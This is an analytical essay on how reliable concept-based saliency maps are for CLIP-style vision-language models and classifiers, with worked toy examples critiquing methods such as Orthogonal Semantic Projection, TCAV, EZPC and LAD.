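The map for "sheep" therefore contains a copy of the map for "dog", scaled by $c$. Bilgiç and colleagues call this copy the ghost signal. If the picture also shows a horse, the map for "sheep" can also contain a scaled copy of the map for "horse".

Suppose "dog" is (1, 0) and "sheep" is (0.6, 0.8), so $c$ is 0.6. A patch on the dog's back has the vector (0.30, 0.05). Its value is 0.30 for "dog" and 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22 for "sheep". The leak accounts for 0.18 of that 0.22.

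Such overlap is the norm. Bilgiç and colleagues compared the text embeddings of all 499,500 pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The average cosine similarity was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10. The highest was 1.00, probably because ImageNet has two classes called "crane".

The equation holds for any linear method, but the map for an absent concept won't necessarily be bright, because the remaining term $V(b_\perp)$ can cancel the leak. If the patch's second coordinate were −0.20 instead of 0.05, its value for "sheep" would be 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02.

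Bilgiç and colleagues define a map as hallucinating if its average for the absent concept is at least as high as its average for the present one. The leak alone also can't meet this definition, because a copy scaled by 0.6 is weaker than the original. The remaining term has to supply the other 40%.

They also measured the correlation between text similarity and hallucination, using the area under the map as the measure of hallucination. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across five methods, so text similarity accounts for only 3% to 12% of the variation (the square of the correlation). The correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't support the claim that overlap between text embeddings is a primary cause of hallucination.

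Several of the five methods aren't linear either. CheferCAM multiplies attention weights by their gradients, sets negative values to zero, and combines the layers by matrix multiplication. AttentionCAM does something similar in the last layer only. DAAM, which works on the image generator Stable Diffusion, averages attention weights after a softmax. Bilgiç and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions but describe LeGrad as linear, using a formula that leaves out the step where LeGrad sets negative gradients to zero. That step can remove a leak entirely. If the leak adds 0.18 and the remaining term adds −0.25, the sum is −0.07, which becomes zero.

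### Overlap without shared meaning

Arbitrary class names have an average similarity of 0.59, which suggests that much of the overlap has little to do with meaning. *Disentangling Hallucinations* includes a photograph of a giraffe and a zebra in which standard methods also highlight regions for "bird", a fairly distant concept.

*When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) reports that CLIP's text embeddings cluster tightly together, while the similarity between an image and its correct label peaks at only about 0.25. *Mind the Gap* (2022) shows that the average similarity between embeddings is well above zero even in networks with random weights, and even when the inputs are random noise. An untrained network has not learned that dogs and sheep are both animals, so this kind of overlap comes from the network's architecture.

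The average embedding gives an estimate of how much of the overlap is common to all class names. Its squared length is almost exactly the average similarity between pairs, or 0.59. If two names are equally close to this average and have a similarity of 0.80, subtracting the average reduces their similarity to (0.80 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59) = 0.51. A similarity of 0.59 would fall to zero. Bhalla and colleagues found that centring the embeddings brought the average similarity between captions to zero, though centring would bring the average close to zero for any set of vectors.

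The leak from "dog" to "sheep" therefore has two sources. One is the component that all texts share, which adds much the same pattern to every map, including the map for an empty text that Li and colleagues examined. The other is what dogs and sheep have in common.

### Rescaled maps

Most programs rescale a map before they display it. They subtract the lowest value and divide by the range, so that the darkest patch becomes 0 and the brightest becomes 1:

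$$M'_i=\frac{M_i-\min M}{\max M-\min M}$$

This is still current practice. *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, for example, describes summing the maps from six layers and then rescaling the result this way.

Suppose the map for "dog" has values of 0.30 on the dog, 0.10 on the horse and 0.05 on the grass. After rescaling, they become 1, 0.2 and 0. If the map for "sheep" is a copy at one fifth of the strength, its values are 0.06, 0.02 and 0.01, which also become 1, 0.2 and 0, so the two maps look identical. Rescaling can therefore make a weak map for a concept that isn't in the image look as convincing as the map for one that is.

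A fixed colour range prevents this. On a scale from 0 to 0.30, the brightest patch in the "sheep" map would reach only a fifth of full brightness. De Santis and colleagues' calibration with random images serves the same purpose. But a fixed range doesn't help when the model's response is nearly the same with and without the concept, as it was for "wheel".

Tests that use only concepts in the picture can't reveal the problem. Bousselham and colleagues tested LeGrad on photographs covering 5,827 classes but made maps only for the classes present in each one.

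*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) describes a test that did include wrong concepts. For each bird species, the researchers chose one correct concept, such as a blue-gray body for the indigo bunting, and one wrong one, such as a red face. They converted CLIP's patch vectors into concept values and set negative values to zero. Maps for the correct concepts fell on the bird, while maps for the wrong ones had almost no overlap with it, so a wrong concept doesn't always highlight the main object. But the test compared the maps only with the bird's outline, so a wrong concept's map that was bright on the branches would also have passed.

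### Orthogonal Semantic Projection

Bilgiç and colleagues' remedy, Orthogonal Semantic Projection (OSP), changes the text embedding before the saliency method uses it. It removes whatever the query shares with a list of other concepts, called the dictionary:

1. Choose the dictionary. In the main version, the language model Gemini 3 Flash lists 40 concepts for each query. Fifteen look similar to it, 15 often appear in the same photographs, five are broader categories and five are narrower ones.
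2. Drop any concept whose similarity to the query exceeds a limit, because removing a near-synonym would delete the query's own meaning.
3. Find the remaining concept that overlaps most with the query, and subtract the query's projection onto it.
4. Find the concept that overlaps most with what is left, and recompute the subtraction for all the concepts chosen so far. Repeat this a set number of times.
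5. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new query.

If $D$ has the chosen concepts' embeddings as its columns, the result $r$ before the last step is

$$r = t - D\,(D^{\top}D)^{-1}D^{\top}t$$

This vector is perpendicular to every chosen concept. In the toy example, with "dog" as the only dictionary entry, "sheep" changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), which becomes (0, 1) after rescaling. The score of the patch on the dog's back falls from 0.22 to 0.05. It doesn't reach zero because the patch's vector isn't exactly parallel to the embedding of "dog". The score of a patch showing a real sheep, with vector (0.20, 0.30), falls only from 0.36 to 0.30.

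Even with the leak removed, the map may not be dark. Suppose a patch of grass has the vector (0.05, 0.10). Its value for "sheep" is 0.11 before OSP and 0.10 after, so the grass is now brighter than the dog. If the program rescales the map, the grass gets a 1, and the hallucination moves from the dog to the grass.

Bilgiç and colleagues argue that OSP also works for nonlinear methods because it changes the query only slightly, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a small change. But the change isn't small in their setup for LeGrad on CLIP, where they set the similarity limit at 0.6 and removed up to 27 concepts. Removing a single concept with a similarity of 0.6 turns the query by 37 degrees, and removing more concepts can only increase that angle.

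The limit is also hard to choose. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) summarises evidence that CLIP's embeddings are unevenly spread and that common and rare concepts lie in different regions. The same cosine similarity therefore may not indicate the same closeness in meaning.

### What the projection changed

Bilgiç and colleagues tested OSP on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. For each photograph, they made one map for the object shown and one for a randomly chosen absent class. The table gives the change in average IoU, in percentage points, for both types of map; lower is better for the absent class. SD 2 stands for Stable Diffusion 2.

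| Method and model | Present concept | Absent concept | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad, CLIP | +2.67 | −0.14 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| LeGrad, SigLIP | +1.67 | −2.59 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| CheferCAM, CLIP | +2.61 | −1.89 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| CheferCAM, SigLIP | +1.94 | +1.80 | 55.5 | 62.6 |
| AttentionCAM, CLIP | +7.82 | +3.29 | 52.7 | 67.7 |
| AttentionCAM, SigLIP | +2.11 | −1.49 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
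| Grad-CAM, CLIP | +6.75 | +0.40 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| Grad-CAM, SigLIP | +4.57 | +2.43 | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| DAAM, SD 2 | +0.63 | −0.46 | 83.1 | 85.5 |

The IoU for absent concepts rose in four of the nine rows, and its average rose from 40.12% to 40.27%. The average for present concepts rose from 48.20% to 51.61%. By this measure, OSP improved the maps for present concepts but did not weaken those for absent ones. Bilgiç and colleagues had tuned OSP's settings on 20 images to widen the gap between the present and absent scores, and they acknowledge that the scores for absent concepts sometimes rise.

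Part of the improvement in IoU may also come from the threshold that turns a map into an outline. The baseline for LeGrad on CLIP, 58.66%, matches the figure Bousselham and colleagues published for a threshold of 0.5, while the version with OSP used a tuned threshold of 0.4.

The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and it rose in every row. It measures both hallucination and how well the correct map locates the object, although Bilgiç and colleagues treat it as a direct measure of hallucination. It compares the object's pixels on the correct map with the background pixels on that map and all the pixels on the wrong map. If the object covers 30% of the image, about 41% of those other pixels come from the correct map. A method can therefore raise its AUROC without weakening the map for the absent concept.

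The results also depend on the choice of dictionary. When the dictionary consisted of the other ImageNet classes in the test, LeGrad's AUROC on CLIP fell from 79.6 to 77.5, while AttentionCAM's rose from 52.7 to 75.2. OSP seems to help weak methods most. In a deletion and insertion test on CLIP, scored with the original text embeddings, the difference between insertion and deletion rose from 0.59 to 2.60 for AttentionCAM and stayed at about 6.6 for LeGrad.

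In an experiment with LeGrad on CLIP, removing three concepts raised the AUROC by 2.0 points, removing five raised it by 2.5, and removing 80 raised it by 1.8. This may be because a few concepts are enough to remove most of the component that all texts share. A dictionary of random words would help test this, but none of the study's four dictionaries was made of random words.

OSP can also be combined with CHILI, since OSP changes the text embedding and CHILI changes the weights of the attention heads. For parts of objects, adding OSP to CHILI raised the average IoU from 43.4% to 51.1% and the average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, from 84.0% to 92.7%. These dictionaries contained at most four entries, taken from the parts annotated for each category.

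Bilgiç and colleagues then asked 200 people from 21 countries to interpret maps. They used 50 photographs that each showed at least two kinds of object, and for each photograph they made maps for two present objects and one absent one. They did this with five methods, each with and without OSP, which produced 1,500 maps. Participants saw a map without its query and said whether the model was focusing on the first object, the second or neither. They also rated their confidence and, after learning the answer, how well the map had helped them understand it.

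OSP produced statistically significant improvements in accuracy, confidence and trust. But the dictionaries in this study contained only the two present objects and the absent one. For the query "sheep", OSP could therefore remove "horse" and "dog", the only two objects that could cause a leak. To build such a dictionary for an unfamiliar photograph, a user would first have to find out what it shows. The study is good evidence that OSP helps people when the dictionary fits the image, but weaker evidence that it helps with dictionaries that a language model generates without access to the image.

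### When shared meaning is the explanation

OSP treats whatever a query shares with other concepts as an error, but a map for the query "feline" should show what cats and tigers share.

Suppose the first coordinate of a toy embedding represents what all felines have in common, the second what is particular to house cats, and the third what is particular to tigers. Then "feline" is (1, 0, 0), "cat" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "tiger" is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A patch with the same vector as either "cat" or "tiger" scores 0.8 for "feline".

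The Gemini dictionary for "feline" would include five narrower concepts, with "cat" and "tiger" probably among them. If OSP removes both, the new query is perpendicular to them, so the cat and tiger patches score zero and the map for "feline" would be dark on every feline in the picture. Whether this happens depends on the limit in the second step. "Feline" has a similarity of 0.8 to each word, so a limit of 0.75 would keep both out of the dictionary and a limit of 0.85 would let them in. Bilgiç and colleagues' tuned limits for this kind of dictionary on ImageNet ranged from 0.6 to 0.95, depending on the method and model.

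They left synonyms out of their WordNet dictionary because including them lowered the average IoU by 1.33 points. But a narrower concept can remove as much of a broad query as a synonym can. ConVis avoids this problem because it links "feline" to "tiger" through WordNet's descendants instead of the text embeddings.

The conflict also arises when a cat-or-dog classifier labels a photograph of a tiger "cat". In the toy example, the tiger patch scores 0.64 for "cat". A map for "cat" that highlights the tiger is hallucinated by definition, since the picture contains no house cat. But if the classifier uses the text embeddings of "cat" and "dog" as its weights, that score is part of the reason for its answer. Removing "tiger" from the query would reduce the score to zero, and the map would no longer show that reason.

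Whether to remove what related concepts share depends on what the user wants to know. Someone searching photographs for house cats should remove what "cat" shares with "tiger", because otherwise tigers will produce false positives. The same removal is right for a bottleneck model that reports to its users that an image contains a wheel. It also suits questions about why CLIP scores one phrase higher than another, since what the phrases share can't explain the difference.

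Someone who wants to know why an image has a high score for "cat", or why CLIP treats two animals alike, should keep the shared part of the text embedding, because CLIP computed the score with the original embedding and a map made with a different one explains a different score. An auditor would also want to see the map for "wheel" on a Model T without visible wheels. A map that is bright on the bodywork suggests that CLIP infers wheels from cars.

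The component common to all text embeddings is easier to deal with, because centring removes it with little loss. "Feline" and "carburettor" share this component, so it carries no information specific to felines, and it doesn't affect which phrase scores highest. The loss matters only when the aim is to explain the exact value of a raw score.

With a linear method, the shared part has its own map, so there is no need to choose between removing that part and keeping it. This map is the original map minus the map for $r$, computed before $r$ is rescaled to length 1. For "cat" on the tiger patch, the original value is 0.64 and the value for $r$ is zero, so all of the 0.64 comes from what "cat" shares with "tiger".

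## Whether the end-task model uses the concept on the map

The map for "striped" can correctly highlight a tiger's stripes in a photograph even if the stripes had no effect on a classifier's answer of "cat". The map depends on the backbone and the query, but the answer also depends on the classifier's head, which may ignore stripes. A concept is encoded if one can read it from the embedding, and used if changing it changes the end-task model's output.

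Suppose an embedding has three coordinates, for feline, canine and striped, and the tiger's embedding is (0.8, 0.1, 0.6). The head's weights for "cat" minus its weights for "dog" are (1, −1, 0). The decision value is then 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and a positive value means "cat". Setting a coordinate to zero removes that concept:

| Concept removed | Its score | Decision value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
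| None | | 0.7 | cat |
| Feline | 0.8 | −0.1 | dog |
| Canine | 0.1 | 0.8 | cat |
| Striped | 0.6 | 0.7 | cat |

"Striped" scores 0.6, so its map could be nearly as bright as the one for "feline", but removing the concept changes nothing. "Canine" has a faint map but does affect the decision value. Removing "feline" changes the output to "dog" because the head has no third option, not because the tiger now looks like a dog.

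### Overlapping directions

The test is easy here because the three directions are perpendicular. Real directions overlap, and Bilgiç and colleagues found that this happens even for arbitrary class names. Suppose the text encoder's direction for "striped" is (0.6, 0, 0.8), perhaps because many captions about stripes describe tigers and tabby cats. The tiger's score for "striped" is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

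The simplest way to remove this concept is to subtract the embedding's projection onto it. That leaves (0.224, 0.1, −0.168), and the decision value drops from 0.7 to 0.12. The whole drop comes from the feline part of the direction, even though it makes the classifier seem to rely heavily on stripes.

Another way is to set the score for "striped" to zero while holding the scores for "feline" and "canine" fixed. The embedding becomes (0.8, 0.1, −0.6) and the decision value stays at 0.7, which is correct for this head. But a photograph may never produce a third coordinate of −0.6, and a head with more than one layer could respond unpredictably to it. The result also depends on which concepts the user thought to hold fixed. If the user leaves out "feline", this method gives the same 0.12 as the simple one.

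### TCAV and Visual-TCAV

TCAV measures how a class score would respond if the features moved slightly towards a concept. If $h_k$ is the score for class $k$, $f(x)$ the features of image $x$ at some layer, and $v$ the concept activation vector, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

$$S_k(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The sensitivity of the tiger's decision value, using the original perpendicular directions, is 1 for "feline", −1 for "canine" and 0 for "striped". The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the sensitivity is positive. A score of 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect, and a score near 0 means it counts against the class.

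A TCAV score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity, so "grass" and "dimples" could have the same score for "golf ball" even if one contributes far more, as De Santis and colleagues point out. The problem is worst for a linear head, whose gradient with respect to the embedding is the same for every image. Any concept with a nonzero sensitivity then gets a score of exactly 0 or 1. A sensitivity of 0.001 gets the same score as a sensitivity of 1, so it is better to report the sensitivity itself.

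Besides its concept map, Visual-TCAV computes an attribution, which estimates how much the concept contributed to a class score in one image. It uses integrated gradients, a method that raises the features from zero to their actual values in small steps and averages the gradient along the way. For feature maps $F$ and class score $z_k$,

$$\mathrm{IG}^k = F\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial z_k(\alpha F)}{\partial F}\,d\alpha$$

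These values add up to the difference between the class score for the image and the score for all-zero features. Visual-TCAV keeps the positive ones and rescales them, so that they sum to 1 for the class whose score rose most and to proportionally less for the others. The attribution of concept $c$ is

$$a^{c,k}=\sum_{\text{positions}}\hat M^c\sum_i \hat p_i^{\,c}\,\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}{}_i^{\,k}$$

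where $\hat M^c$ is the concept map and $\hat p_i^{\,c}$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly feature map $i$ goes with the concept. Suppose two feature maps have rescaled values of 0.4 and 0.2 at some position, their $\hat p$ values are 1 and 0.5, and the concept map is 0.9 there. That position adds 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.45. In one of De Santis and colleagues' examples, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian value.

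They tested the attributions on networks they had trained to depend on a known cue, a coloured square with the letter C, T or Z for cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They trained five networks, with the matching square on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, then tested each on 200 images per class that carried the wrong letter. A network must have depended on the object if it still classified these images correctly, and on the letter if it didn't.

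The attributions broadly followed the accuracies. As accuracy on cucumbers fell, the attribution of "cucumber" fell and that of the letter T rose, because the networks were now classifying most of the mislabelled cucumbers as taxis. TCAV scores for the networks trained with letters stayed high for both objects and letters, so they didn't show which mattered more.

The network trained on fully tagged images had learned to classify any picture without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it contained a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z an attribution of almost zero, but neither method can express the rule itself, because an attribution built from positive evidence in the picture can't assign a value to missing letters.

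Visual-TCAV also has trouble when concepts share feature maps. A feature map that responds to both tiger stripes and cat fur would count towards both concepts, even if the head used it only for the fur. De Santis and colleagues caution that the attributions are therefore not additive across concepts. They have so far applied the method only to convolutional networks.

### Writing the score as a sum over concepts

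When CLIP classifies images from class names alone, one can try to rewrite the class score as a sum over concepts. EZPC, the method in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, does this with a matrix $A$ that has one column $a_j$ for each concept. For an image embedding $v$ and a class-name embedding $t$, the new score is

$$(vA)\cdot(tA)=\sum_j (v\cdot a_j)(t\cdot a_j)$$

Each term is large only if both the image and the class name match the concept. Suppose the tiger's values are again 0.8 for feline, 0.1 for canine and 0.6 for striped. If the values for "cat" are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, its terms are 0.72, 0.02 and 0.06. If the values for "dog" are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, its terms are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.06. "Striped" adds 0.06 to both scores, so it helps explain each score but not why "cat" scores higher.

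The columns of $A$ start as CLIP's text embeddings of phrases that the language model GPT-3 proposed for the classes, 4,751 of them for ImageNet. Training then balances two losses. One keeps each column close to its phrase, and the other keeps the class probabilities close to CLIP's. The table compares accuracy when a fifth of the classes were left out of training, as the harmonic mean of the percentages for the classes used in training and those left out:

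| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 38.9 |
| CUB | 47.4 | 46.5 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet | 53.0 | 48.1 | 30.0 |
| Places365 | 36.2 | 35.2 | 28.2 |

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* presents the explanations from its method, EZPC, as faithful by construction, because the concept terms add up to the score. This is true of EZPC's own score, but it applies to CLIP only as far as the two scores agree, and EZPC is five points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet.

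Agreement wouldn't show whether the model uses the concept either. Replacing $A$ with $AQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation of the concept space, changes the concept terms but leaves every class score the same, so the scores can't determine how much each concept contributed. Only the loss that ties the columns to their phrases can, and it conflicts with the other loss. Giving the other loss 100 times more weight raised the ImageNet-100 figure from 68.2 to 69.2, but unrelated concepts then appeared among the top contributions.

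Even at the normal setting, some of the top concepts did not appear in the image, such as a hammock in an image classified as "sea". The average profile for cardinals, which are red birds, included "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs).

The published figures for EZPC's maps cover only the indigo bunting. The brightest point fell on the bird in 96.7% of images for the blue-gray body and in 1.7% for the red face, but the 96.7% would be just as high if the blue-gray body made no difference to which species CLIP chose. One could test whether CLIP uses the concept by comparing its term for "indigo bunting" with its term for the closest rival species, then removing the concept and checking whether CLIP chose a different species.

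### Fitting named concepts to a frozen classifier

Many classifiers have neither CLIP's backbone nor text in the head. For these, *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to supply the names and the classifier's own features to determine what the names refer to. In its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a language model lists 25 visual concepts for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. LAD then makes copies of each picture, typically 49, and draws a small red circle at a different grid point on each copy. CLIP scores the copies against each concept, and the scores form a coarse map for that concept.

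If $\bar A$ holds the classifier's features at every position and $S$ holds the CLIP maps, LAD looks for one direction per concept, the columns of $W$, that best rebuild the features:

$$\min_{W\ge0}\ \tfrac12\big\lVert \bar A-SW^{\top}\big\rVert^2$$

For a new image, the method keeps $W$ fixed and finds the maps that best rebuild that image's features. The map a user sees therefore comes from the classifier's encoder, though CLIP influenced the direction used to compute it.

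Akash and colleagues tested a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes with insertion and deletion tests that add or remove concepts instead of pixels. Higher is better on both, because their deletion score measures how much the prediction worsens. FACE, CRAFT and ICE are older methods that also split features into parts but give the parts no names:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
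| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| LAD with learned maps instead of CLIP's | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The last row is their main evidence that language does more than label the parts. But FACE, which uses no language, has the best deletion result, so a decomposition can find decisive directions without language. The learned maps also differ from CLIP's in more than meaning, since they were free to take any shape. Fitting $W$ to CLIP maps for 25 random phrases would separate the effect of meaning from the effect of that freedom.

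On retinal photographs, LAD also led on deletion, scoring 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE. The classifier was a DenseNet-121 with a balanced accuracy of 75.5%, and a medical version of CLIP produced the maps.

These tests show that the directions matter to the classifier, but they don't check whether each direction represents the concept it is named after. If CLIP's map for "whiskers" covers the whole face, LAD will probably learn a direction for faces. Removing that direction would damage the prediction, and the test would wrongly attribute the damage to whiskers.

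LAD also reports a percentage for each concept in an image, which is the concept's share of the rebuilt features, not of the class score. For the tiger, if the concept directions were perpendicular and had length 1, the shares would be 0.8/1.5, 0.1/1.5 and 0.6/1.5, or 53%, 7% and 40%. "Striped" would get the 40% even though this head doesn't use it.

### The smallest sets that keep or change the answer

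As with patches, removing concepts one at a time can miss a concept the model uses if another makes up for its loss. Suppose "feline" and "whiskered" each add 0.4 to the tiger's decision value and "canine" subtracts 0.1. Removing either of the first two leaves 0.3, so the answer is still "cat" and each concept looks unused. Removing both lowers the value to −0.1 and changes the answer.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for sets of concepts. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the answer, here "feline" and "whiskered" together. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that is enough to keep the answer whichever other concepts are removed, here either "feline" or "whiskered" alone. A set is minimal if no concept can be dropped from it without losing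 that property.

They get the concept directions from CLIP's text encoder. If the classifier has a different backbone, a linear aligner converts its embedding to CLIP's space, where the removal takes place, and a second aligner converts the result back. They compare three ways to remove concepts:

- Ortho, their own method, sets the scores of the removed concepts to zero and holds the scores of all the others on the list fixed, as in the second way of removing "striped" above. With the concept directions as the columns of $C$, the original embedding $z$ and the desired scores $t$, the new embedding is $r=z-C(C^{\top}C)^{+}(C^{\top}z-t)$, where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse.
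- SpLiCE sets the weights of the removed concepts to zero in its weighted sum and adds up the rest.
- LEACE learns from labelled examples how to change embeddings as little as possible so that no linear classifier can detect the concept in them.

Any of these may also alter concepts that the user meant to keep. SpLiCE can change the answer before any concept is removed, because its weighted sum only approximates the embedding. This happened so often with one network, VGG19, that Canizales and colleagues stopped using SpLiCE with it. They also left out every image whose answer changed when all the concepts were kept, so their results cover only the remaining images.

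With 300 concepts, testing whether a single one is enough to keep the model's answer would mean trying 2²⁹⁹ combinations of the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that putting a concept back never moves the answer away from the original. They then need only one test, with all the other concepts removed. Their experiments support the assumption, but it can fail when a concept counts against the answer. If "whiskered" added only 0.05 to the decision value, the model would still classify the tiger as "cat" with every other concept removed. Putting "canine" back would lower the value to −0.05 and change the answer to "dog".

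They ran the search on zero-shot CLIP, a ResNet-18 and VGG19, using photographs of animals and vehicles as well as satellite images. For pictures of cars that the ResNet classified correctly, one version of the search with Ortho found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive explanations per image. Most explanations applied to few images. In most cases they studied, ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image, and short ones applied more widely than long ones.

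Some of the common explanations made sense, such as "harbour" for ships and "forest" for deer, but others did not. "Fairy" and "coal" were each among the most common explanations for CLIP's label "annual crop", and one for "ship" combined boat, sausage, wreck and sea. Canizales and colleagues take such cases as signs that the model relies on irrelevant cues. They could equally be signs that concepts overlap, since the direction for "fairy" may contain something that CLIP does use for crops. When 1,602 different sets can change the answer, a word's presence in one of them is weak evidence that the model uses that concept.

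None of this produces a map, but the two kinds of explanation complement each other. If "harbour" is enough to keep the answer "ship", the concept map for "harbour" can show where the harbour is in the picture.

### Text queries beside a classifier without text

In *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision–Language Learning*, Bappy, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an image-text model on nine kinds of medical image, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers to its image embeddings. These classifiers never receive text, but the paper illustrates them with 21 example images and concept maps for text queries such as "pituitary, medical image". Each map is gradient times input at a late layer, with negative values set to zero.

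Bappy and colleagues state that these maps explain the similarity between the image and the query, and are not gradients of the classifier's score. A reader could easily miss this because each map appears under the name of a classification task and its query names the correct class.

Their own examples suggest that a classifier can be accurate even when the query's map looks wrong. In a brain scan with a pituitary tumour, four of the five models they compared responded strongly around the sellar region, where the pituitary gland sits. The fifth, ConceptCLIP, produced a different pattern. Yet a linear classifier on ConceptCLIP's embeddings had the second-best balanced accuracy on this task, 92.6%, ahead of three of the models whose maps looked right. This is one selected scan, so it can't establish a trend.

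The same formula could have been used to explain the linear classifier itself, by replacing the gradient of the image-text score with the gradient of the classifier's score. This needs no query. The resulting class map couldn't identify the tumour's properties, but it would depend on the weights used to make the decision.

For a linear head, one can also connect the two maps by splitting the weights as Bilgiç and colleagues split text embeddings. If $w$ is the difference between the weights of two classes, $c$ a concept direction of length 1 and $w_\perp$ the part of $w$ perpendicular to it, a map method $V$ that is linear in the direction gives

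$$V(w)=(w\cdot c)\,V(c)+V(w_\perp)$$

The first term is the concept map multiplied by the head's sensitivity to the concept. For the tiger, this sensitivity is 1 for "feline" and 0 for "striped", so the stripes map contributes nothing to the decision's map, however bright it is. Sensitivities need to be compared with a baseline, because unrelated directions are rarely exactly perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so a cosine of 0.05 between $w$ and $c$ would be little evidence that the head uses the concept.

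### What it would take to blame "feline"

A bright map for "feline" can't show whether Giulivi and Boracchi's cat-or-dog classifier would label a tiger "cat" because it is feline. To find out, someone would first have to train the classifier, collect tiger photographs that it labels "cat", and check that its weights have a clear component along the "feline" direction.

That check will probably succeed, but it won't be enough. "Feline" and "cat" have similar embeddings, so nearly anything that makes an animal look like a cat will lie partly along "feline". A better test would remove "feline" while holding fixed the competing explanations, such as fur, whiskers and pointed ears, and then remove each of them while holding "feline" fixed. "Cat" should not be held fixed, because that would also fix much of the decision. Removing an unrelated concept with a similar score would show how often the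 answer changes even when the removed concept is irrelevant.

If the answer usually changes when "feline" is removed and rarely otherwise, the explanation has support. Evidence from photographs would strengthen it, since an edited embedding may not match any possible picture. Foxes have fur, whiskers and pointed ears but belong to the dog family, while lions are felines with rounded ears. If the classifier labels lions "cat" and foxes "dog", that supports the feline explanation. If it labels the foxes "cat" as well, the ears and whiskers are the better explanation, even though the tiger's map for "feline" would look the same in both cases.

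## What localisation scores and human judgements show

Researchers usually evaluate a concept map by checking whether it highlights the regions where people see the concept. This measures the map's plausibility but not its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model's score depends on. A map can have either quality without the other.

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a water ouzel, a bird that feeds in streams. CLIP names the bird correctly, but their CCI map, which they make by blocking attention to groups of patches, is brightest on the surrounding water. If CLIP does depend on the water, the map is faithful, but its IoU with a box around the bird would be close to zero. A map that covered the bird would score very well even if it hid the role of the water.

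Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) note in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* that an edge detector can produce a convincing map because objects have edges, even though its output doesn't depend on the model. They also point out that a perfect map can get a low localisation score if the model is poor. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the saliency method or the model is at fault.

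### Seven methods on paintings

Schneider compared seven methods on two art collections with hand-drawn boxes, using CLIP without further training. ArtDL has 3,793 boxes in 59 classes, which include saints and attributes such as the ointment jar. IconArt has 4,931 boxes in ten classes. She turned each map into a box as in the bird test of ConVis. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes at two IoU thresholds. Objects count as small if they cover less than 1% of the picture. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants of Grad-CAM.

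| Method | ArtDL, 0.30 | ArtDL, 0.50 | ArtDL, small objects, 0.30 | IconArt, 0.30 | IconArt, 0.50 | IconArt, small objects, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 52.3 | 30.2 | 20.7 | 28.8 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LeGrad | 43.8 | 25.5 | 17.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 8.5 |
| gScoreCAM | 38.2 | 17.3 | 8.9 | 23.4 | 11.2 | 6.8 |
| ScoreCAM | 35.6 | 16.7 | 6.7 | 24.1 | 10.4 | 4.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 26.8 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
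| LayerCAM | 24.8 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 17.8 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 24.2 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

Low resolution partly explains the low scores for small objects. Six of the methods ran on a convolutional CLIP, ResNet-50×16, whose last feature maps are 12 × 12 grids, so one cell covers 0.7% of the picture. If an object covers 0.3% and the map marks only the cell containing it, the IoU is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Enlarging the map smoothly can produce a smaller box, but it adds no information about where in the cell the object is.

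Schneider attributes the lower scores on IconArt to its many small objects (46% of the boxes, against 19% in ArtDL) and its more specialised subjects. Size can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP Surgery also did worse on IconArt's medium objects (24.5%, against 49.5% in ArtDL) and large ones (66.2% against 74.9%). The explanation about specialised subjects is doubtful, because "beard", "angel" and "nudity" make up 59% of IconArt's boxes and recognising them doesn't require much knowledge of art.

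Repeated objects may matter more. Each map produces only one box, so if a painting has five separate angels and each counts as a test case, at least four will fail at an IoU threshold above 0.5. IconArt has almost five boxes per picture but only ten classes, so repeats are probably common.

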